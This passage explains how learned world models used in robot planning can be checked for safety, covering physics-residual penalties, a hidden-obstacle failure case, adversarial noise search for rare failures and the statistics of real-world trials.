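The simulator supplies the mass matrix M and the term b, which covers gravity and the other forces. For example, a 1 kg pendulum on a 1 m rod has M = 1, and b = 0 at its lowest point. A torque of 2 N·m there causes an acceleration of 2 radians per second squared. If the network predicts 2.5, the residual is 0.5.

The true acceleration always satisfies the equation, so if M and b are exact, r is just M times the network's prediction error. This seems to contradict Chandra and colleagues' statement that their formulation keeps the residual from reducing to this error. The penalty steers the policy away from actions whose effects the network predicts badly, which makes it more like a penalty for uncertainty than a test for impossible motion. The researchers report a success rate more than 7 percent higher on a sliding task and faster learning, all in simulation.

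### What a safety argument would need

A robot's plan can be unsafe even when its rollout passes every physical check. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, describes a case in which a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view and its internal state loses track of the obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. The predicted drive along the empty path could still conserve energy and momentum perfectly. To show that the plan is safe, a developer would also need evidence that the robot keeps track of hazards it can't currently see and can stop in time when a prediction is wrong.

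Planning also has to account for the different outcomes that the same action can have. If dropping an open bag of coffee beans spills them one time in ten, a single rollout will miss the spill 90 percent of the time, and ten rollouts will all miss it 35 percent of the time, even if the model is perfect. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for such outcomes by adjusting the random noise from which a video generator starts. A vision-language model scores whether the harmful event occurs, and a penalty keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise so that the video remains plausible. This raised the share of failures detected from 54 to 94 percent, and choosing actions that avoided those failures raised a robot policy's success rate from 39 to 71 percent. "Plausible" here means likely according to the world model, so the search can miss failures that the model has never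 learned to predict, and it may still need a physical check to discard impossible ones.

To rely on the rollouts, the developer would need evidence that the training data cover the actions the planner chooses, as the CURE certificate requires, and that the model predicts failure when those actions fail in reality. Wang and colleagues add that when a model is used as an evaluator, its simulated conditions must cover those of actual use.

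Real trials provide the most direct evidence, as long as they use the plans the planner selects. If 300 independent trials produce no failures, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent under the same conditions. That may be enough for sorting blocks, but not for driving near people. Retraining the world model can change which plans the planner selects, so the developer would have to repeat at least some of the trials after each update.
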